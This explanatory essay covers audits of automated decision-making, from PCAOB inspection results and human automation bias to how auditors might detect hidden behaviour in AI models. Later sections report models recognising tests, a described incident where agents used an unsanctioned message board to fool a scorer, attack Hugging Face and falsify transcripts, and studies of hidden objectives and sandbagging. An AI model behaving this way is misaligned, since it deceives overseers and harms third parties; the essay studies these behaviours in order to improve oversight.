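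George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that this may already have affected its findings. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that a fall as large as the Big Four's, from 20% to 8% in a year, would happen by chance about one time in 14,000. Based on the earlier trend, he would have expected a rate of 14% to 17%. The reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the year before they all had the same date. One explanation is that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. The last report was for EY, where the board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work.

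Kramer admits that this is speculation. EY attributes the improvement, which began before the board changed, to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the BDO and Grant Thornton audits they inspected. The statistics don't establish whether the auditors or the inspectors changed.

Evidence from outside the PCAOB could help show whether the Big Four's audits have really improved. If they have, fewer of their clients should later have to correct their accounts, whatever the inspectors wrote. Foreign regulators offer a rougher comparison. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that 35% of inspected audits in a worldwide survey had at least one finding in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. Regulators differ in what they inspect and count as a finding, so this doesn't prove that the American figure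 is too low, but it gives Congress a reason to ask whether it is. Kramer thinks that Congress could obtain the confidential drafts, and that companies' audit committees could ask their auditors what had changed in the final versions.

Kramer could raise his doubts only because the law makes the PCAOB publish a report on every inspection, with the number of audits it reviewed and the number that failed. California's AB 1405 doesn't require its agency to inspect finished audits or publish failure rates. If that agency became too friendly with the auditors on its register, outsiders would have no comparable figures to help them detect it.

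## Whether an audit can tell when people no longer make the decision

An auditor can be honest, skilled and regularly inspected, and still check a procedure that no longer describes how cases are decided. The written procedure for the city's eligibility tool might say that a caseworker considers each application together with the tool's recommendation, makes the decision and signs it. Caseworkers can stop making the decision in practice even if the written procedure stays the same.

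### Four ways a decision moves

The caseworkers may start approving the tool's recommendations without reading them. If each has 60 applications a day and the tool is usually right, that is the easiest way to finish on time. Something similar happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and demanded money back when the two didn't match. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), many employees processed the debt notices without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

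A vendor can also decide most cases through the thresholds it sets. Suppose its default settings put every applicant who scores below 40 or above 70 in a "clear" queue, which a caseworker signs off in batches of 100. If 85% of applicants land in that queue, the vendor's choice of thresholds has settled most cases. If caseworkers study the other 15% carefully, an auditor who samples only those files will overestimate how much of the deciding people do.

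A supplier's update can change outcomes even when city staff do nothing differently. In the earlier example, refusals rose from 12% to 19%, or 700 more per 10,000 applications, although nobody at the city had chosen the increase.

Finally, an AI agent may act between two human signatures. It might ask an applicant for missing payslips, choose between two conflicting income figures, and close the file if nobody replies within ten days. A caseworker signs when the agent starts and again when it has drafted the decision letter. She never sees the choice between the two figures, and the files the agent closes never come back to her for the second signature.

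An auditor who compares the written procedure with the organisation chart and the signatures would pass the city in all four situations. If the city can't see the vendor's threshold, the new model or the agent's steps, its process contains an opaque layer, meaning a part that the people accountable for the decision can't inspect.

Organisations may not notice when people no longer make the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions without realising it. New York's hiring law applies only if a score carries enough weight in the decision, and it relies on employers to judge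 that weight correctly.

### Why requiring a human reviewer may not help

Lawmakers have often responded to automation by requiring that a person be involved in the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

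A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid because, read literally, it doesn't cover decisions with even nominal human involvement. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges instead frequently overrode tools that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. None of the seven policies precisely defined "meaningful" input.

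Green's larger objection is that a safeguard people can't carry out makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its staff can oversee a tool, and to win public approval, before using it. This is a strong argument against assuming that human review works, but it doesn't show that review always fails. Green mentions Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

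### What experiments on automation bias found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment on this bias in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

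Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians did. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. This difference probably overstates the harm, because the other group had correct advice. Physicians working without AI might have scored somewhere in between.

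A warning can help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians did a similar task. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The ratings came from three other language models, so some of these physicians may just have deferred to those models instead.

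Deference is hard to tell from honest agreement unless someone records what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 736 questions alone, then let them change their answers once they had seen an AI's answer and its sources. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

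In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. These numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the AI may have judged its sources more favorably. But the results suggest that asking caseworkers to check a tool's citations may not protect anyone when the citations look good.

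People may also follow a tool they know to be flawed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone, and others had advice from an AI that either ignored sex and nationality or strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned participants with the biased AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well, so some may have expected the biased AI to make them money, an incentive that a real bank could also create.

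Other studies have found much less deference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, so some of the stronger results may come from online workers who had little reason to be careful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That figure looks lower than the radiologists' partly because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Time pressure made the mistakes worse but no more frequent.

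*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying its output. Because the research results are mixed, an auditor can't infer from them how the city's caseworkers behave.

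### What two EU rulings let people ask for

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU had to determine where a decision had taken place. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, it gave her her score and a broad description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

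Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On a narrower reading, SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated the score, wouldn't have had to explain it because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it generally wouldn't have the information.

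An auditor applying this ruling would look at what happens to people with low scores, regardless of who signs the letter. Suppose the eligibility tool recommends refusal below a score of 50, and caseworkers refuse 97% of those applicants. That doesn't prove the tool is making the decision, because the caseworkers may have read the same bank statements and reached the same view. Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off is more revealing. If caseworkers refuse 96% of people who score 49 and 7% of people who score 51, the cut-off almost certainly determines the outcome, since the two groups should be nearly alike. The court didn't say what percentage counts as drawing strongly on the score.

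The city couldn't count a manager's January approval of the cut-off as meaningful human involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO, in draft guidance, doesn't treat designing a system as meaningful human involvement in itself, because it happens before any real decision.

If the score counts as the decision, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit firm, Dun & Bradstreet, then sent her information that suggested her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data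 would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

An auditor can test this kind of explanation. If the vendor says the tool refused someone because of her income, the auditor can lower the income in a copy of her application and see whether the recommendation changes.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted more information, including the formula and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's own score. The CJEU didn't make this list a general requirement, but it would greatly help an auditor check whether similar people got similar scores.

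The rights of access in the two rulings belong to the person affected, the regulator and the courts, not to a private auditor. A city that wants its auditor to have the same information therefore still needs an audit clause.

### What an override rate can show

The easiest figure for an auditor to get is the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that staff reject. Suppose the eligibility tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, and staff override it in 0.2%. That makes 500 errors and 20 overrides, so even if every override is right, staff correct only 4% of the errors. In general, the share of errors that staff correct can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

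The same 0.2% override rate would be perfect if the tool made only 20 errors and staff caught them all. So when a tool is accurate, a low override rate is weak evidence that people no longer make the decision. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%, so even ideal reviewers would rarely have had reason to reject its answer. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The police could be catching every error if VioGén is wrong 5% of the time, but at most a quarter of them if it is wrong 20% of the time.

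The auditor therefore needs a separate estimate of the error rate. Experienced caseworkers could decide a random sample of 400 cases without seeing the recommendations. If 20 of the recommendations turn out to be wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Even at 3%, staff who override 0.2% of recommendations correct at most about 7% of the errors.

A high override rate isn't reassuring by itself either, as the American judges show, so the auditor should also check how many overrides were right. A minimum override rate would be a poor target for the city, because staff could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

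*Human review*, in the ICO's audit toolkit, recommends keeping a log of overrides with the reason for each. This is sensible but could discourage overrides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a caseworker has to write a paragraph to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click, she will probably accept more of them. The city could ask for a one-line reason whether she accepts or rejects.

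### Planted errors and replayed cases

Airport screening software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and records whether screeners notice them. The EDPS suggests similar techniques for people who supervise automated decisions. An auditor could slip 100 invented applications with wrong recommendations into the caseworkers' queue. If the caseworkers catch 12, they would probably catch between 7% and 20% of similar real errors. This works however accurate the tool is, because the auditor knows how many errors it inserted.

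The auditor should invent the applications so that no real family loses its benefit. Some errors should contradict the first page, while others should be noticeable only by comparing two documents. The auditor should spread the errors over several months, because people become less watchful when errors are rare, and a sudden run of mistakes would put them on guard.

Planted errors show whether staff notice mistakes, but not how the tool affects their judgement overall. For that, the auditor can replay old cases whose correct outcome is known. The auditor removes the original decision and gives the cases to caseworkers who haven't seen them before. Half the caseworkers, chosen at random, see the tool's recommendation and half don't. The results might look like this:

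| Old cases | Caseworkers right without the recommendation | Caseworkers right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool was wrong | 70% | 25% |
| Tool was right | 80% | 97% |

If the tool errs in 5% of cases, then on these figures it raises the caseworkers' overall accuracy from about 80% to 93%. It also makes them much worse at catching its errors. The council needs to know both, because the tool may be worth keeping even though the caseworkers are a poor safeguard against its errors.

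The auditor could instead have each caseworker answer before seeing the recommendation, as Chanda and colleagues did. This needs fewer people and shows who changed their mind. But a caseworker who has just committed to an answer may defer to the recommendation less than she normally would. For the same reason, the city might want to have caseworkers answer first permanently in its harder cases.

### Timestamps, workloads and change logs

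Time per case is easy to measure. If an application runs to 30 pages and the typical caseworker approves the recommendation in 20 seconds, she hasn't read it. A long time is weaker evidence that she has, because she may have left the file open while doing something else.

Timestamps also don't show why staff hurry or agree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the software's choice, but the EDPS reports that they were overworked and had too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An auditor would have to interview the advisers to learn this.

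These checks on staff would not reveal a change made by the vendor or its supplier. To find one, the auditor needs a log of every change to the model, the cut-off score and the tool's instructions, with the date and the name of the person who approved it. The auditor can then compare the log with the weekly refusals. Suppose the vendor raised the cut-off from 50 to 55 in June, and 800 of 10,000 applicants scored in between. That one setting would have changed 800 recommendations, and the auditor could ask who at the city agreed to it. If refusals jump when no change was logged, the city's weekly test on old applications can show whether the model has changed. All this depends on a contract that secures the records and notice of changes.

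An agent's log should list each action that could affect the outcome and whether a person saw it before it took effect. If the agent closed 90 of 1,000 applications as incomplete and no caseworker looked at them, the override rate for the other 910 leaves out those 90 people.

### What the tests can miss

Caseworkers who know that an audit is under way may read more carefully until it ends. Timestamps and override records from before the audit help show how they usually work.

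Many decisions also have no single correct answer. If the rules allow extra help in cases of "exceptional hardship", two experienced caseworkers may reasonably disagree about whether a family qualifies. A replay could still show that the tool's recommendation sways them, but not whether it sways them in the wrong direction.

Green notes that long use of a tool can weaken the skills needed to check it. Caseworkers who have relied on the eligibility tool for five years may do badly without it, which would make the tool look better in a replay than it would have when it was new. They may also miss errors in the sample the auditor uses to estimate the tool's error rate. The auditor could instead use recently retired staff or caseworkers from a city without the tool.

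If an agent leaves a payslip out of its summary, a caseworker could study every word of the summary and still approve a wrongful refusal. The auditor should therefore include some planted errors that she can catch only by checking the summary against the original documents.

When staff rely heavily on a system, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation, or treating the system as if it made the decisions by itself. An auditor who took this approach would hold the eligibility tool to the contract's 0.5% limit on wrongful refusals without assuming that caseworkers will catch its mistakes. The city could then give caseworkers fewer files, or accept that the tool decides and offer applicants a quick appeal to someone who hasn't seen its recommendation. An appeal costs less than reading every file, but Green warns that many people lack the means or the knowledge to ask for one.

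## Whether an audit can tell how an AI model reaches its decisions

If the city accepts that its eligibility tool makes the decisions in practice, its auditor has to find out how the model inside the tool makes them. Correct answers in a test don't show this. Suppose a local charity helps most eligible applicants and attaches the same cover letter to every application it helps with. One model might compare each applicant's income and rent with the rules, while another might rely mostly on whether the charity's letter is attached. Both could get 590 of 600 old cases right. If the charity stopped sending the letter, the second model would start refusing eligible people, and the city could not have predicted this from the test results.

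An auditor who suspected that the letter affected the recommendations could remove it from copies of the applications and see whether the recommendations changed. But this test only works for shortcuts the auditor thinks to check, and nobody has a list of all the shortcuts the model might have learned in training.

### How many tests it takes to see a rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 independent cases. The chance of missing the behaviour in all n test cases is 0.999^n. For an auditor to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, 0.999^n must be no more than 0.05. The smallest n that meets this limit is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 cases. For rare behaviours, three divided by the rate is a good approximation, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million cases would take about three million tests.

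A model that does something harmful in an average of one in 1,000 requests would do it about 1,000 times a day if it answered a million requests a day. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests would still have a 37% chance of missing it.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour every time it occurs. If reviewers notice it only half the time, the auditor needs about 5,990 cases. The cases must also be independent. An auditor who writes 100 versions of each of 30 applications has 3,000 tests, but may learn little more than from the original 30. If the tool goes wrong only for people with income from two countries, and none of the 30 applicants has such income, testing more versions of their applications won't reveal the problem.

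An auditor can often do better by deliberately looking for failures, for example by inventing applicants with unusual incomes. This is a good way to show that a failure can happen, but a poor way to measure how often it does. For this reason, Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates from its own audits. Its testers were searching for interesting failures and often adjusted scenarios to suit the models they were testing, so another model might look safer only because nobody had tailored a scenario to it.

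### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025, testers were checking whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views when the model replied, "I think you're testing me", and asked them to be honest about what they were doing, according to Fortune (2025). The testers called the test "somewhat clumsy".

A model can behave differently in tests without any plan to deceive. Tests often share features, such as made-up company names or an obvious temptation, and a model may have learned in training to be more careful when it sees them. It would then behave better in the audit than with customers.

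*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of research by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and change their behaviour. The 25 experts the institute interviewed disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence of how it would act outside a test.

An auditor can need many more test cases if the model sometimes recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the model recognises four tests in five and never shows the harmful behaviour in those. The rate of that behaviour in tests falls from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, so the auditor needs nearly 15,000 cases instead of 2,995. If the model recognises every test, no number of cases is enough. The auditor usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, so can't work out how many to run.

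The city's auditor can reduce the problem fairly easily by sending real past applications through the live service, in the usual format and at the usual times of day. The auditor can also compare the test results with logs of ordinary use. If the tool refuses 12% of applicants in the test and 19% of similar applicants in the logs, something differs between the two, though the cause may not be that the model detected the test. Auditors of frontier models have a harder job because the situations that worry them most, such as a chance for the model to copy its weights to an outside server, seldom appear in ordinary logs. They have to stage those situations, which makes the test easier for the model to detect.

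### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor who reads it may find a statement that the model is probably being tested, or that the charity's letter settles the matter. But a model produces this text much as it produces an answer, and the text may not mention everything that affected the result.

In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with the research organisation Transluce on whether models act differently depending on who seems to be asking. They used Claude Code, a programming assistant that can give the model the user's email address, and added a name and a job. They tried 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks were not directly related to the user's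 identity. Claude had to predict what it would do in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or respond to a potentially harmful request.

On average the differences were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just predicted, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard problems. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These shifts were much too consistent to be due to chance.

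The differences were larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence in its predictions was 5.0 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, than with an ordinary user, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. It treated borderline requests from Emily Bender, a linguist, as suspicious 14 points more often than an ordinary user's. The researchers then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Askell's name had produced one of the largest effects on Claude, so these results probably overstate how models respond to a typical researcher.

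Written reasoning would have given an auditor few clues. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%, although the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. Older models mentioned the user's identity more often. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Models that rarely mentioned the user's identity still changed their behaviour.

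It isn't clear why most newer models stopped mentioning the user. One plausible reason is that they can do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did and that this was unintentional. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor over time.

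Another possibility is that the user's name affects the answer without becoming a step in the reasoning. Claude's confidence still fell when Zhong and colleagues switched its reasoning off, which supports this. This possibility could explain why the remarks are missing now, but not why older models made them.

The shifts did no obvious harm in these tasks, but auditors should be careful about logging in under a well-known name or an audit firm's email address. They could run most tests from accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts, repeat some from the firm's own account, and report any differences in the results.

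### The message board at OpenAI

Investigators can still learn a great deal from a model's written reasoning, as METR did when it examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the permitted method. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software.

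About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had written each agent's instructions, but many agents on the board were soon doing work that other agents had assigned. METR estimated that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others.

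Decisions about what to do next were therefore now being made somewhere that OpenAI had not set up and, at first, was not watching. An auditor who compared the official instructions with the final scores would have missed this. Reading a single agent's transcript would have shown that orders were arriving, but might not have shown who sent them or why.

METR's investigators had the board's messages and the agents' transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. To check how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though many of the transcripts were incomplete. Other auditors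 could easily use this check whenever a company claims to have handed over complete records.

METR used these records to work out how the attack developed and why the agents took part. The agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway because they thought it would help the group. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in. Agents also falsified parts of their transcripts. The falsified passages METR found were all small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

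METR could say much less about what caused the behaviour. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down and locked away after the attack, so the investigators couldn't question it or run it again to test, for example, whether an agent with a solvable task would have joined in. One researcher pointed out that agents had learned in training to cooperate with each other in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers. METR couldn't follow this up because its agreement with OpenAI limited it to seven questions and a period that ended on 13 July. The agreement didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

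Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear anywhere in METR's 91 pages. The investigators relied on what the agents wrote and did, and as far as the published reports show, nobody examined what was happening inside the main model. The agents' writing might have been enough to stop the attack. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on them at the time. This is OpenAI's own estimate, but it is easy to believe because the agents wrote so openly about their plans. Such monitoring would be less reassuring for a model that wrote down less of its reasoning.

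### Experiments with a planted aim

When auditors investigate a real model and find nothing, they can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers have therefore trained models with a known hidden aim and asked other people to discover it.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind at Anthropic and published it in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second program that scores the model's answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that were only described in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores, whether or not the result helped the user.

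Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing nothing about this aim or how the researchers had planted it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data for suspicious documents, used unusual prompts to draw out information from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often label. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim.

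This is some evidence that auditors need more than black-box access. But the only team without the weights also lacked the training data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The data was unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. A real developer's training data would be far larger and might contain nothing so explicit.

A later paper, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), reported less favourable results for white-box tools. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They then trained each model further to make it unlikely to disclose its behaviour. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model many times and ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers used a generous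 standard, counting an attempt as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, a black-box one in which another model wrote varied prompts and the agent read the replies, raised this to 58.0%. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On one of the easier groups of models they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on harder groups they often made no difference or lowered it. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

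A tool could also work well on its own and still fail to help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. At other times the agent couldn't separate useful output from noise, or had good evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. The agent was Haiku, a small model, and a human expert or a stronger agent might have got more out of the same tools. So the two experiments don't really contradict each other, since the successful teams at Anthropic were skilled people who also had the training data.

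The UK's AI Security Institute studied the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, in which a dangerous model might hide an ability by deliberately doing badly in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models. Two had learned to underperform in certain tests, while the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to tell them apart. After 160 hours using prompts, transcripts and readings of internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging.

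The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a model on a single correct answer from a test was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. The researchers suggest that developers use this kind of training to remove sandbagging before a test, even if they can't tell whether there was any. An auditor who wants to do this needs the right to train a copy of the model.

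| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Messages to the model only | 0 of 1 team |
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data as well | 3 of 3 teams |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% of attempts |
| Taylor and colleagues | Prompts, transcripts and internal activity | 1 of 5 models |
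| Taylor and colleagues | Training the models as well | 2 of 5 models |

Only the British contest included harmless models, so only it measured false accusations, which matter a lot if hidden aims are rare. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden aim, and an auditor catches 58% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Among 100 models, the auditor would correctly flag about three and wrongly flag 19, so a regulator who blocked every flagged model would mostly be blocking harmless ones.

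Planted aims may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its chain of thought, or the training that worked so well here might not work on it. These results come from too few models to provide an error rate for real audits.

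### Tools that read a model's internal activity

A model's activations are the numbers it computes between receiving a question and giving an answer. They are the hardest of the opaque layers to examine, because even someone with permission to look at the numbers can't read them. Interpretability research tries to work out what they mean. An auditor who could read them well could get around several of the problems above, since a model that writes nothing about being in a test might still represent internally that it is in one.

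Researchers have made real progress on this question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a snapshot of the model's activity, recorded as numbers, into a description in ordinary English. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. The researchers train the two together until the rebuilt numbers are close to the real ones, which is possible only if the description carries much of the information in the snapshot.

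Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a separate trial on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, AI agents with the new tool did better than agents without it. The agents with the tool could succeed even without the training data that had helped the teams in 2025.

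The descriptions still need checking, because the training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the numbers and doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions. In principle, the copies could come to use a phrase in a way that helps the second copy rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader.

Such a tool may also share the faults of the model it came from. Fornasiere and colleagues tested activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), they built one oracle from a model with a fixation on Italian food and another from a model with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle was good at spotting the other model's fixation but often missed its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word. The English-description method also starts from copies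 of the model under study, so it might have a similar blind spot. An auditor could build the tool from an earlier version of the model, but would need some reason to think the earlier version didn't have the same fault.

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly at a full account of how neural networks work. In December 2026 it said it now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may stop being enough. Lindsey reports that tools which translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from seeking full explanations a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.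 According to Henry, that team found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length, which describes the models in the Hugging Face attack fairly well.

An auditor therefore shouldn't clear a model just because an interpretability tool found nothing, or condemn it because of one alarming description. AISI thinks today's methods largely work for current systems when developers use several together, but it lists more than 20 ways they could get worse. The most serious would be a switch to models that do all their reasoning internally and write none of it down. The experts disagreed about whether developers will make that switch. If they do, auditors will have to rely much more on interpretability.

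For now, these tools are probably most useful for helping an auditor decide what to test. Suppose the eligibility tool runs on an open-weight model, so the city's auditor can read its internal activity, and the descriptions of that activity often mention a charity's cover letter. She can check whether the letter matters by removing it from 300 applications and running them again. If the tool now rejects 60 people it had found eligible, she has shown that the letter affects its decisions, and the council can understand that result without knowing anything about activations.
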